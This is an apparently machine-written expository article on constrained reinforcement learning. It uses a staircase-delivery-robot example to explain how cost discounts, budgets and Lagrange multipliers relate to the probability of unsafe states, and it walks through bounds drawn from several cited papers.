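# How the cost discount and the trade-off coefficient bound the probability of unsafe states in constrained reinforcement learning

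## Costs, discounts and budgets in constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the outcome (the reward), and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, for outcomes the designer wants to limit, such as collisions or falls. The agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping its cost low. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the mathematical form of this problem to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and describe it as the prevalent formalism in recent work on safety.

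What counts as "low" depends on two numbers that the designer has to choose. The cost discount sets how much a fall an hour from now counts relative to a fall in the next second, and the trade-off coefficient sets how much reward is worth giving up to avoid a fall. Neither number is the probability of falling, which is usually what the designer cares about.

### A robot near a staircase

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building with an open staircase. At every step the robot is in some state (its position, heading and load) and takes an action, such as driving forward or turning. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state. The new state is partly random, because the wheels may slip on a wet floor, but its probability depends only on the present state and action. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process. A policy,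 written π, is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state, possibly at random. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to finish.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 10 when it hands over the parcel. The reward return adds up the rewards of a run, multiplies the reward at step t by γ_r to the power t, and averages over all the trajectories that the policy may produce:

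J_r(π) = E[ r_0 + γ_r r_1 + γ_r² r_2 + … ]

The reward discount γ_r lies between 0 and 1 and makes earlier deliveries worth more. At γ_r = 0.99, a parcel is worth 8.18 if it arrives at step 20 and 5.47 if it arrives at step 60. The robot can take either a 20-step shortcut along the edge of the staircase or a 60-step back corridor. On the shortcut, one run in twenty ends at step 10 with a wheel over the edge. The shortcut still has the higher reward return, 0.95 × 8.18 = 7.77, so an agent that maximizes only reward will take it.

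### The cost signal and the budget

One remedy is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the robot slips. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that such penalties rarely guarantee anything, because an agent may still choose a collision with a 100-point penalty if the expected reward elsewhere is greater or the penalty has the wrong scale. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the cost separate from the reward. The designer marks a set of unsafe states, here every state in which a wheel hangs over the top step, and assigns a cost of 1 to those states and 0 to all others.

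The standard statement of the problem comes from Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who call it the state constraint. With d for the cost budget (they write ξ), it reads:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) = E[ c_0 + γ_c c_1 + γ_c² c_2 + … ] ≤ d

Their version sums over an episode of fixed length, and they note that the key ideas extend to endless tasks. The cost has its own discount, γ_c, which can differ from the reward discount, γ_r. Many presentations use a single γ for both, including those of Bista and of Kushwaha and colleagues. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) keeps γ_c separate and allows it to equal 1, which means no discounting.

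With γ_c = 0.99, the robot's shortcut has a discounted cost return of 0.05 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.045 and the corridor has 0. A budget of d = 0.02 therefore forbids always taking the shortcut but allows always taking the corridor. If the robot instead picks the shortcut at random on 44 percent of its runs, its expected cost return is 0.02, which meets the budget, and its reward return rises from the corridor's 5.47 to 6.49. In general, the best policy within a budget on expected cost may have to randomise.

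### Weighing cost against reward

Most algorithms do not attack the constrained problem directly. They maximise a weighted sum instead,

J_r(π) − λ J_c(π),

where the trade-off coefficient λ says how much reward one unit of cost is worth. For the delivery robot the two routes tie at λ = 51, since the shortcut gains 2.30 in reward and adds 0.045 in cost. Below 51 the robot takes the shortcut on every run, above 51 never.

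The number 51 depends on the scale of the rewards. If a delivery had earned 1,000 points, the tie would have come at 5,100. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) likewise held λ at about 0.06 to 0.15 in simulated navigation tasks, where rewards are in the tens, and at about 20 to 30 in locomotion tasks, where rewards run into the thousands.

When the two discounts are equal, the weighted sum is the ordinary return of a robot whose reward at each step is r − λc, so any method for unconstrained problems can train on it, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out. When the discounts differ, reward and cost can't be combined this way, because the weight of cost relative to reward at step t is λ(γ_c/γ_r)^t, which changes over time. At γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.999, this weight is about 2.5 times as large at step 100 as at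 step 0. The robot can still learn, but it needs separate value estimates for reward and cost. Many safe-learning methods already have both in the form of a reward critic and a cost critic, which are learned functions that predict the return from a given state.

A designer who starts from a budget does not know the right λ in advance, so the algorithm searches for it. After each round of training it compares the measured cost return with the budget and applies the update

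λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d)),

with a small step size η. The coefficient rises when the cost exceeds the budget, falls when the cost is under it, and never drops below zero. In this role λ goes by the name of Lagrange multiplier. Bista describes it as a learned price of constraint violation.

In the robot example, suppose the search starts at λ = 40 with a step size of η = 100, which is large because the costs are so small, and the robot finds its best route again after every update. The shortcut is best at first. Its cost is 0.025 over budget, so λ rises by 2.5 per update until it passes 51. The corridor is then best, and its cost is 0.02 under budget, so λ falls by 2 per update until the shortcut is best again. In the long run the robot uses the shortcut after 44 percent of the updates. The average cost therefore settles on the budget, but each policy along the way is well over or well under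 it.

The same problem occurs in larger systems. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) compare the usual update to integral control, in which a controller reacts to the accumulated error. They report that the update's oscillation and overshoot lead agents to violate their constraints during training, and they damp the swings by adding terms that respond to the current error and its rate of change. According to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a penalty that switches on only after a violation can lag behind the policy when the cost estimates arrive late. Tetteh and Fleming add that, when neural networks are used, the multiplier does not guarantee that even the average cost will meet the budget. The search for λ is a separate problem from whether any λ is large enough to make unsafe states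 unattractive altogether.

### Four measures of safety

All of the above concerns J_c. Whether a low J_c makes the robot safe depends on what "safe" means over many steps, and writers on the subject often confuse four quantities:

- the expected number of unsafe visits, which is the expected sum of the costs without any discount;
- the discounted cost return J_c, in which later visits count for less;
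- the probability that the robot is in an unsafe state at one given step;
- the failure probability, that is, the probability of at least one unsafe visit within a horizon of T steps.

Suppose two robots each run for 100 steps, and a run continues after a slip. The first goes over the edge on only one run in a hundred, when it gets stuck there at step 50 and stays for the remaining 50 steps. The second goes over the edge with probability 0.005 at every step, independently of earlier steps, and recovers immediately.

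| Robot | Expected unsafe visits | Discounted cost return (γ_c = 0.99) | Probability at one step | Failure probability over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets stuck | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 before step 50, then 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Clips the edge | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.005 | 0.39 |

The expected number of visits is the same for both robots, yet the second is 39 times as likely to go over the edge at least once. Comparing their worst single steps would even make the first robot look more dangerous. With costs of 0 and 1, the expected number of visits is the sum of the single-step probabilities, and J_c is the same sum with shrinking weights. The failure probability also depends on whether the visits are concentrated in a few runs or spread over many, which does not affect either sum.

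Tetteh and Fleming give an example from the benchmark tasks they study, which last up to 1,000 steps and allow an average total cost of 25. A policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has an average cost of 10. This is well within the budget, although the policy has a failure probability of 10 percent and each failed episode has a cost of four times the budget. A policy that makes exactly one unsafe step in every episode has a much lower average cost of 1, but a failure probability of 100 percent.

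The right measure depends on the harm. The number of violations is a sensible measure for a robot that briefly exceeds a speed limit. But if a robot is at the top of a staircase, its first fall may disable it, so the probability of failure matters far more than the number of falls.

Wachi and colleagues distinguish these requirements. Besides the state constraint, they list a limit on the expected cost at each step and a joint chance constraint, which caps the failure probability itself. They call the chance constraint quite challenging to solve directly and note that most earlier work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. That difficulty largely explains why researchers so often constrain J_c instead of the probability they actually want to limit.

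This substitution can go unnoticed. Kushwaha and colleagues first describe J_c as "essentially" the discounted probability of failure and then, a few examples later, treat it as the failure probability itself. The two are equal if a run can incur the cost only once and γ_c equals 1. The robot that gets stuck can incur the cost more than once, so even without a discount its cost return is 0.50, fifty times its failure probability. For the robot on the shortcut, the two differ because γ_c is less than 1.

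### Why discount costs at all

A cost discount γ_c below 1 keeps the expected sum of costs finite when a task has no natural end, although setting γ_c to 1 would remove one source of confusion. If a robot works indefinitely with a fixed chance of an unsafe visit at every step, its expected number of visits is infinite, whether that chance is one in two hundred or one in a million. With γ_c = 1, both cases would therefore exceed any finite budget. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, state the bound on the discounted sum as c_max/(1 − γ), where c_max is the largest cost in one step. For costs of 0 and 1 and γ_c = 0.99, the return cannot exceed 100.

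Discounting also makes the learning update converge. To estimate the future cost from a state, the algorithm repeatedly replaces its current guess with the immediate cost plus γ_c times its guess for the next state. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) reviews why this works. Each full sweep of updates multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of guesses by at most the discount, so the guesses converge to the same answer from any starting point. At a discount of 0.9, it takes up to 44 sweeps to reduce an initial error to one percent of its size, and at 0.99 it takes up to 459. At exactly 1, this argument no longer guarantees that the error shrinks.

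Discounting also reduces the variance of cost estimates. An estimate of a long-run total adds up many random terms, and their noise accumulates. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which deals with operating costs in queueing systems, calls the accumulated variance potentially "devastating" when the system takes a long time to return to its starting condition, and introduces a discount to reduce it. But the discount also biases the estimate. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a direct trade-off in which a discount closer to 1 gives noisier estimates with less systematic error. For a safety cost, the bias leads to underestimation because the discount suppresses late accidents. At γ_c = 0.99, a fall at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004.

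These reasons are mostly computational. Dewanto and Gallagher usefully distinguish a discount that belongs to the environment from an artificial one that belongs to the solution method. An environmental discount is easy to defend for rewards. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) mentions that early payments earn interest and that people and animals appear to prefer immediate rewards. Neither argument applies well to a robot falling down a staircase, because a fall next week damages the robot as badly as a fall today. The discount can still be read naturally as a fixed chance that the robot is switched off at each step, in which case a late fall may never happen.

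In practice, the algorithm's discounted costs and the task's budget are often on different scales. Lim and Yoo observe that many safe-learning tasks set the budget as an undiscounted total per episode, and they insist that the limit and the return use the same scale. In the implementations that Tetteh and Fleming tested, the value functions train on discounted targets, while the evaluation adds up undiscounted costs. If 25 unsafe steps are spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, the discounted return is only 2.5 at γ_c = 0.99. An engineer who applied the limit of 25 to the discounted return would therefore permit 250 unsafe steps per episode.

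A budget means little without knowing its discount, and even then it limits a weighted count of unsafe visits. The delivery robot that splits its runs between the two routes meets its budget of 0.02 exactly, but it goes over the edge on 2.2 percent of its runs. The budget and the probability are close only because the slip comes early, at step 10, before discounting has reduced its cost much. In general, what do the cost discount γ_c, the budget d and the coefficient λ together imply about the probability of at least one unsafe visit?

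## What a discounted cost return measures

J_c is the failure probability when each run incurs at most one cost and that cost is not discounted. If either condition is dropped, J_c measures something else.

### Runs that end at the first unsafe state

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, start from the probability itself. They mark a set of error states, which end the run, and define the risk of a state x under a policy π as the probability that a run from x ever reaches one of them:

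ρ^π(x) = P( s_t is an error state for some t | s_0 = x )

One of their examples is a chemical plant that may explode when its temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The reward is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to express an explosion in units of yield when people could die. They therefore limit the risk separately, which requires defining it in a way that a learning algorithm can estimate.

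A small change to the decision process provides one. After an error state the agent moves to an added resting state, where nothing more happens, and it pays a cost of 1 on that single move. All other moves cost 0. A run that reaches an error state then has a total cost of exactly 1, and any other run has a total of 0. The expectation of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, which gives their Proposition 4.1:

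ρ^π(x) = E[ c_0 + c_1 + c_2 + … | s_0 = x ]

The proof requires only that the cost occur at most once per run. The sum is the probability of ever failing if runs have no time limit, or of failing within T steps if they are limited to T steps.

The result holds for each starting state separately, but J_c is usually an average over starting states. If a delivery robot starts from one of fifty offices at random and always falls when it starts from one particular office, J_c is only 0.02. Geibel and Wysotzki avoid this averaging by imposing their limit at every starting state of interest.

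The undiscounted sum can be hard to learn. Suppose a robot circles a safe room forever. The learning update sets the risk of each state to the average risk of the states that follow. Any constant satisfies this on the circle, so if the estimate is 0.7 for every state, the update never corrects it to the true value of 0. Geibel and Wysotzki can guarantee convergence if, for example, every policy eventually ends the run. Their algorithm may also oscillate when the reward is discounted and the risk is not. They suggest using a discounted risk instead, which never exceeds the true one. The agent can learn with the discounted risk and use a second, undiscounted estimate to check whether its policy is still within the risk limit.

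### The discount as a random deadline

Let τ be the step at which a run first enters an unsafe state, with τ = ∞ if it never does. If the run ends there and γ_c is below 1, its discounted cost is γ_c^τ after a failure and 0 otherwise, so

J_c = E[ γ_c^τ ], where γ_c^∞ counts as 0.

For the shortcut past the staircase, this gives the earlier figure of 0.045.

This expectation is again a probability, but of a different event. Suppose that after every step a biased coin, independent of everything the robot does, stops the run with probability 1 − γ_c. Let N be the last step before the run stops. Then P(N = n) = (1 − γ_c)γ_c^n for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The run gets as far as step t if the first t tosses all let it continue, so

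P(N ≥ t) = γ_c^t.

This is exactly the weight that J_c puts on a failure at step t. Averaging over the possible failure times gives

J_c = Σ_t P(τ = t) γ_c^t = Σ_t P(τ = t) P(N ≥ t) = P(τ ≤ N).

The discounted cost return is therefore the probability that the robot fails no later than a random deadline. At γ_c = 0.99, the deadline comes at step 99 on average, at step 68 or earlier in half of runs, and at step 1,000 or later in only about one run in 23,000.

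Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) prove the complementary statement in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*. Their discounted safety value is the probability that no violation has occurred by the deadline, so subtracting it from 1 gives J_c. They would prefer the probability of staying safe forever, but the learning equations for that quantity generally do not shrink errors from one update to the next, while those for the discounted value do.

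Published versions of this result differ in small details that matter when setting a budget. In a remark, *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) gives the probability of reaching step t as γ^t(1 − γ). That is the probability that the deadline falls exactly at t, and it is too small by a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99. *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) derives the deadline interpretation for a desirable target instead of an unsafe state. It describes the event as arrival strictly before the deadline, but its sum includes the deadline step. The strict version would equal γ_c J_c, which is only one percent smaller at γ_c = 0.99.

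The probability that an episode ends need not be the same at every step. In *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023), the weight on each step is the probability that the episode lasts at least that long, whatever the distribution of lengths. If every run lasts exactly T steps, the weight is 1 up to step T and 0 afterwards, and the same derivation gives the ordinary failure probability over T steps. A geometric discount starts to fall immediately and never reaches 0, so for T of at least 1, no choice of γ_c reproduces the fixed-horizon weights.

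The derivation multiplies P(τ = t) by P(N ≥ t), which is valid only if the deadline is independent of the run. Dewanto and Gallagher credit the general result to a 1994 book by Martin Puterman and warn that a constant discount may misrepresent endings that depend on states or actions. Suppose a supervisor switches the delivery robot off whenever it wobbles near the stairs. Many runs then end just before a fall, so a J_c computed with the average switch-off rate would overestimate how often the robot falls.

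### An average over horizons

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, reach the same quantity without a random deadline. They assume that the unsafe region is absorbing, which means that an agent that enters it never leaves. They split the region into an entry state, which the agent passes through once, and a final state, where it stays. Only the entry state has a cost of 1. Their safety requirement is

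(1 − γ_c) Σ_h γ_c^h P(safe through step h) ≥ 1 − δ,

and they show that it is equivalent to J_c ≤ δ. Write F(h) for the probability of having failed by step h. Their proof then has four steps:

1. The entry state occurs at most once, so the undiscounted cost up to and including step h is 1 if the run has failed by then and 0 otherwise. Its expectation is F(h).
2. The weights (1 − γ_c)γ_c^h add up to 1. Subtracting the left side of the requirement from 1 therefore gives the weighted average of F(h) over all h.
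3. Replace each F(h) by its expected sum of costs and exchange the order of summation. The cost at step t appears in the sum for every h ≥ t, so its total weight is (1 − γ_c)(γ_c^t + γ_c^(t+1) + …) = γ_c^t.
4. What remains is the expected sum of γ_c^t c_t, which is J_c.

The weights are the probabilities of the random deadline, so the two results agree. The paper's main text defines safety only up to step h − 1, while the appendix proof includes step h. Only the appendix version gives J_c without an extra factor of γ_c.

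The requirement that Wagener and colleagues call a chance constraint limits a weighted average of the failure probability over horizons to δ, but it doesn't hold the probability to δ at every horizon. At γ_c = 0.99, steps 0 to 99 receive 63 percent of the weight, and all steps after 1,000 together receive about 0.004 percent. A policy can therefore satisfy the requirement with δ = 0.01 and still fail with probability 1 within 1,000 steps.

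### Steady hazards and late failures

Suppose an agent fails with the same probability h at every step until its first failure, which ends the run. It first fails at step t with probability h(1 − h)^t, so

J_c = Σ_t γ_c^t h(1 − h)^t = h / (1 − γ_c(1 − h)).

For a per-step failure probability of h = 0.001 and a cost discount of γ_c = 0.99, the discounted cost return is 0.001/0.01099, or about 0.091. The probability of failure is much higher, at 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63, over 1,000 steps and 1 over an unlimited run. The return is lower because discounting has the same effect as ending the run at random, with a chance of about one in a hundred at each step. Failure has a chance of about one in a thousand at each step, so it happens before the random ending in roughly one run in eleven.

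A second agent always fails at step 500 and never earlier. Its J_c at γ_c = 0.99 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so it meets a budget of 0.01 even though it fails on every run that reaches step 500.

| Cost discount γ_c | J_c with a steady hazard of 0.001 | J_c with certain failure at step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0099 | less than 10⁻²² |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.0066 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.9999 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
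| *Failure probability over 1,000 steps* | *0.63* | *1* |

Which agent looks safer depends on the discount. The second agent has the lower J_c when γ_c is below about 0.9975, and the first does when γ_c is above that. Either ranking can be appropriate, depending on how long the robot works. Over 400 steps, the first agent's steady hazard causes a failure in a third of runs, while the second agent never fails, so the second is the better choice for a robot that works short shifts. For a shift of 1,000 steps, the first is the better choice.

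J_c can also be higher than the failure probability the designer has in mind. At γ_c = 0.9999, J_c is 0.91 for the agent with the steady hazard, while its probability of failing within 1,000 steps is 0.63. J_c is higher because the random deadline usually falls much later than step 1,000. Discounting understates the probability of ever failing, but it can overstate or understate the probability of failing within a fixed number of steps if the runs continue beyond it.

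Two properties hold for any agent whose run ends at its first failure. If J_c is exactly 0 for some γ_c between 0 and 1, the agent never fails, because any possible failure would add a positive amount to J_c. As γ_c approaches 1, J_c rises towards the probability of ever failing. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves both properties for safe arrival at a goal in a system without randomness, where arriving after N steps has a discounted value of β^N, for a discount β, and an undiscounted value of 1. Neither property helps much when J_c is small but positive, because for any fixed γ_c below 1, an agent that is certain to fail can have a J_c arbitrarily close to 0 if it fails late enough.

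### Runs that continue after an unsafe state

Many tasks continue after the first unsafe state, including the benchmark tasks mentioned earlier, which have a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The cost can then occur repeatedly, so a run's total cost is no longer limited to 0 or 1. A lemma in *Mismatched No More* (2021) states that the discounted sum of any sequence of numbers equals its expected undiscounted sum up to and including a geometric deadline. For costs, J_c is therefore the expected number of unsafe steps by the deadline, which can exceed 1 and so is not always a probability.

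For the delivery robot on the shortcut, J_c is 0.045 if the run ends when a wheel goes over the edge. If the robot instead hangs there forever and incurs a cost of 1 at every step, J_c is 4.5, although the robot slips just as often. The table below gives the same comparison for an agent with a steady hazard of 0.001 per step and γ_c = 0.99.

| After the first unsafe step | J_c | (1 − γ_c)J_c | Probability of failing by the deadline |
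|---|---|---|---|
| The run ends | 0.091 | 0.0009 | 0.091 |
| The agent recovers at once and faces the same hazard again | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.091 |
| The agent stays unsafe forever | 9.1 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

With immediate recovery, J_c is close to the probability of failing by the deadline only because repeated failures before the deadline are rare. If the hazard were 0.02 per step, J_c would be 2, while that probability would be 0.67.

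Some authors multiply the return by 1 − γ_c, which always gives a number between 0 and 1 and, for runs that continue, a probability. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) proves that the state at a geometric random time follows the discounted distribution of visited states, so (1 − γ_c)J_c is the probability that the agent is in an unsafe state at the deadline. This equals the probability of having failed by then if the agent never leaves the unsafe region, but it omits any failure the agent has recovered from by the deadline, which is why the middle row of the table shows 0.001 instead of 0.091.

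These two extremes limit what J_c can reveal when the designer does not know how long unsafe episodes last. Each run that fails by the deadline contributes at least one unsafe step, so J_c is never below P(τ ≤ N). After a first failure at step τ, the discounted costs add up to at most γ_c^τ/(1 − γ_c), so (1 − γ_c)J_c is never above it. Together,

(1 − γ_c) J_c ≤ P(τ ≤ N) ≤ J_c.

At γ_c = 0.99 the two ends differ by a factor of 100. Paternain and colleagues use a discounted sum of this kind, which counts safe steps and continues after the first violation. They point out that averaging a required safety level over time gives a constraint that is necessary but not sufficient for that level, so they tighten it. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that a limit on cumulative cost is not equivalent to a limit on failure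 probability. A suitable limit on the expected number of unsafe steps guarantees a low failure probability, but it also excludes policies that rarely fail but stay unsafe for a long time when they do.

A designer can restore the exact relation by ending the run artificially. Geibel and Wysotzki do this in a task where the level of a tank must stay within set limits. The first violation sends the process to the resting state, since further violations cannot increase the probability of failure. But ending the run also cuts off later rewards, which gives the agent an extra reason to avoid failure if those rewards are positive and can make failure attractive if they are negative. In the tank task all rewards are zero or negative, and Geibel and Wysotzki set the value after a violation to zero, reasoning that the controller could choose the ideal outflow from then on.

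Another option is to let the run continue to a fixed last step H, record in the state whether a failure has occurred, and apply the cost only at the end. Every failure then has the same weight, and J_c = γ_c^H × (failure probability over the run). *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) proves this for rewards given at the end of a run. Discounting then leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if all runs have the same length. If runs can end early, the weight again depends on when they end, and the ranking may change. The budget has to shrink by the same factor. For a failure probability of 0.01 over 1,000 steps at γ_c = 0.99, it would be about 0.0000004. The agent also receives no cost signal until the last step, and the paper notes that such sparse signals are less suited to long tasks.

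## From a cost budget to a bound on failure probability

Mestres and colleagues found that constraining the failure probability directly tended to stall learning in their robot tasks, possibly because the signal is sparse, and they went back to constraining a discounted sum of costs. A designer who does the same still wants to know the failure probability over T steps, and two inequalities give an upper bound on it in terms of J_c.

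### Two inequalities

The first is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Take as events "the agent is in an unsafe state at step t", for t from 0 to T. With τ again the step of the first unsafe visit,

P(τ ≤ T) ≤ Σ_{t=0}^{T} P(s_t is unsafe).

The right side is the expected number of unsafe steps up to T, without any discount. The second inequality brings the discount in. Since γ_c is at most 1, γ_c^t is at least γ_c^T at every step up to T, so each ratio γ_c^t/γ_c^T is at least 1. Multiplying each term by its ratio can only increase the sum:

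Σ_{t=0}^{T} P(s_t is unsafe) ≤ (1/γ_c^T) Σ_{t=0}^{T} γ_c^t P(s_t is unsafe) ≤ J_c / γ_c^T.

The last step holds because costs after step T are never negative and so can only add to J_c. Together,

P(τ ≤ T) ≤ J_c / γ_c^T.

A designer who wants a failure probability of at most δ up to step T can therefore set the budget to

d = δγ_c^T.

The random deadline N from the previous section leads to the same bound. If the agent fails by step T and the deadline is at T or later, the agent has failed by its deadline. The deadline is independent of the run, so P(τ ≤ N) is at least P(τ ≤ T) × γ_c^T. Since J_c is at least P(τ ≤ N), dividing by γ_c^T gives P(τ ≤ T) ≤ J_c / γ_c^T.

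Wachi and colleagues prove only the undiscounted step, which they trace to a 2015 paper by Masahiro Ono and others on robotic space exploration. They call the undiscounted limit on unsafe visits a conservative approximation of the chance constraint, meaning that any policy that meets the limit also meets the constraint. Their theorem requires γ_c = 1, but their definition of the state constraint allows only discounts below 1. Applying the theorem with a discount below 1 and setting the discounted budget to δ would give a weaker guarantee than intended, because the factor γ_c^T would be missing.

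### Where the bound is exact and where it is loose

The delivery robot on the shortcut slips at step 10 on one run in twenty, and its J_c at γ_c = 0.99 is 0.045. For T = 10, the bound is 0.045/0.904 = 0.05, which equals its failure probability. The bound is also exact for any other agent that can be unsafe only at step T. If the probability of being unsafe at that step is p, J_c is pγ_c^T and the bound is p.

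This example also shows that justifying a budget above δγ_c^T requires more information about the agent, for instance that all the danger comes early. Without such information, the agent might be unsafe only at step T, and it could then meet the larger budget and still fail with a probability above δ.

The bound is loose when danger comes early, because it must also hold for slips as late as step T. For T = 60, the length of the corridor route, the bound for the robot on the shortcut rises to 0.083, though its probability of slipping is still only 0.05.

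The union bound is loose for a different reason: it counts every unsafe step of a run separately. The table covers the two robots from the first section, which run for 100 steps (T = 99) at γ_c = 0.99, and a new version of the first robot whose run ends as soon as it goes over the edge.

| Robot | J_c | Bound J_c/γ_c^T | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets stuck at step 50 on one run in a hundred | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
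| The same, but the run ends at the first unsafe step | 0.0061 | 0.016 | 0.01 |
| Clips the edge and recovers immediately | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.39 |

For the robot that gets stuck, the bound is 65 times the failure probability. Ending the run at the first unsafe step removes most of the excess because each failure then has only one unsafe step. The remaining gap between the bound of 0.016 and the failure probability of 0.01 comes from the discount alone.

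This looseness affects what an agent learns. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) describes earlier methods that use Boole's inequality to constrain a lower bound on the probability of staying safe instead of the probability itself. In its experiments, this could produce policies significantly safer than the designer had asked for. The robot that gets stuck would easily satisfy a chance constraint of δ = 0.05, but its 0.5 expected unsafe visits are ten times what the undiscounted budget allows. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on the reward lost by excluding such policies.

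### The theorems of Paternain and colleagues

Paternain and colleagues reach the same budgets by tightening their constraint on the average probability of being safe. If the constraint only required an average of 1 − δ over the T + 1 steps of a task, it would allow about 50 unsafe steps per run at δ = 0.05 and T = 1,000.

They therefore raise the required average by δT/(T + 1), to 1 − δ/(T + 1). In terms of costs, the expected number of unsafe steps over the whole run must then be at most δ. Their Theorem 1 states that any policy meeting this constraint stays safe through step T with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is the bound above with γ_c = 1.

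Theorem 2 covers endless tasks with a discount. The required level is now 1 − δ plus a slack of δ[1 − γ_c^T(1 − γ_c)], all divided by 1 − γ_c because the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ_c). After simplification, the constraint on safe steps becomes

Σ_t γ_c^t P(s_t is safe) ≥ 1/(1 − γ_c) − δγ_c^T.

An agent that is safe at every step scores 1/(1 − γ_c), and J_c is the amount by which a policy falls short of that score. The constraint is therefore J_c ≤ δγ_c^T, and any policy that meets it is safe up to step T with probability at least 1 − δ.

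Both theorems follow from a lemma that holds for any weights that never increase over time. Its proof rewrites the constraint in terms of unsafe steps, drops all steps after T, replaces the remaining weights with the smallest of them and applies the union bound. The permitted weighted sum of unsafe visits is always δ times the weight at step T. For the random episode lengths of the previous section, this weight is the probability that an episode lasts until T.

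A budget is useful only if some policy can meet it, so Theorem 1 assumes that there is a policy with a failure probability of at most δ/(T + 1). Theorem 2 assumes that there is one whose probability of ever failing, over an unlimited run, is at most δγ_c^T(1 − γ_c). For δ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the first limit is about one in 20,000, and the second, with γ_c = 0.99, is about two in 100 million. Paternain and colleagues add that, for the undiscounted problem, the safe policy can be found in practice only if there is another policy that is safer by some margin.

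These assumptions are demanding because the proof allows for the worst case, in which an agent that fails is unsafe at every step of the run. If runs end at the first unsafe state, a policy meets the discounted budget when its probability of ever failing is at most δγ_c^T. A robot with the same tiny chance of failure at every step is certain to fail eventually, so it can't satisfy the assumption of Theorem 2, but it still meets the budget if that chance is small enough. The assumption is sufficient for a solution to exist, but many tasks that violate it will also have one.

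The guarantee of Theorem 2 stops at step T, as Paternain and colleagues point out, and the bound weakens quickly after that. With a budget of δγ_c^T, the bound on the failure probability by step T + k is δ/γ_c^k, whatever the value of T. For δ = 0.05 and γ_c = 0.99, it exceeds 1 after 299 further steps. A tighter proof would not help, because an agent that is safe through step T + 298 and certain to fail at the next step still meets the budget. For γ_c = 0.999, the bound exceeds 1 after 2,995 further steps.

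### An equal allowance at every step

The undiscounted theorem permits δ unsafe steps in expectation over T + 1 steps, or δ/(T + 1) per step. Mestres and colleagues keep this allowance when the costs are discounted and calculate the effect on the guarantee.

In their version, an unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1) and a safe step costs −δ/(T + 1), so the agent receives a small credit for each safe step. The expected discounted total through step T must not exceed 0. Moving the constant part to the other side gives

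J_c ≤ (δ/(T + 1)) (1 + γ_c + … + γ_c^T),

where J_c now stops at step T. The discount shrinks late costs, but it leaves the early credits almost intact. An agent can therefore build up credit early and spend it on a late failure, which then counts for very little.

Their Proposition 4 measures the damage with the factor

κ(γ_c) = (1/(T + 1)) (1 + γ_c^(−1) + … + γ_c^(−T)) = (1 − γ_c^(T+1)) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ_c)γ_c^T).

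The closed form on the right applies for γ_c below 1. At γ_c = 1 the factor is 1, and it grows as the discount falls. The permitted J_c equals δκγ_c^T, so dividing by γ_c^T bounds the failure probability by δκ instead of δ. The excess over the intended level is at most

δ(κ − 1) ≤ δT(1 − γ_c)/(2γ_c^T).

The simpler expression on the right comes from writing γ_c^(−k) − 1 as (1 − γ_c^k)/γ_c^k. The numerator is at most k(1 − γ_c), the denominator is at least γ_c^T, and the average of k from 0 to T is T/2. For a fixed horizon, the excess therefore shrinks to zero in proportion to 1 − γ_c as γ_c approaches 1.

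The proposition also covers a smoothed cost, which gives safe states less credit the closer they are to the boundary of the safe set. The smoothed cost is never lower than the original, so a policy that meets the smoothed constraint also meets the original constraint. Mestres and colleagues use it to keep the agent away from the boundary, and report that it worked better in practice with γ_c below 1 than the undiscounted version.

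To restore the intended level δ, they divide the allowance per step by κ, which gives

δγ_c^T(1 − γ_c)/(1 − γ_c^(T+1)).

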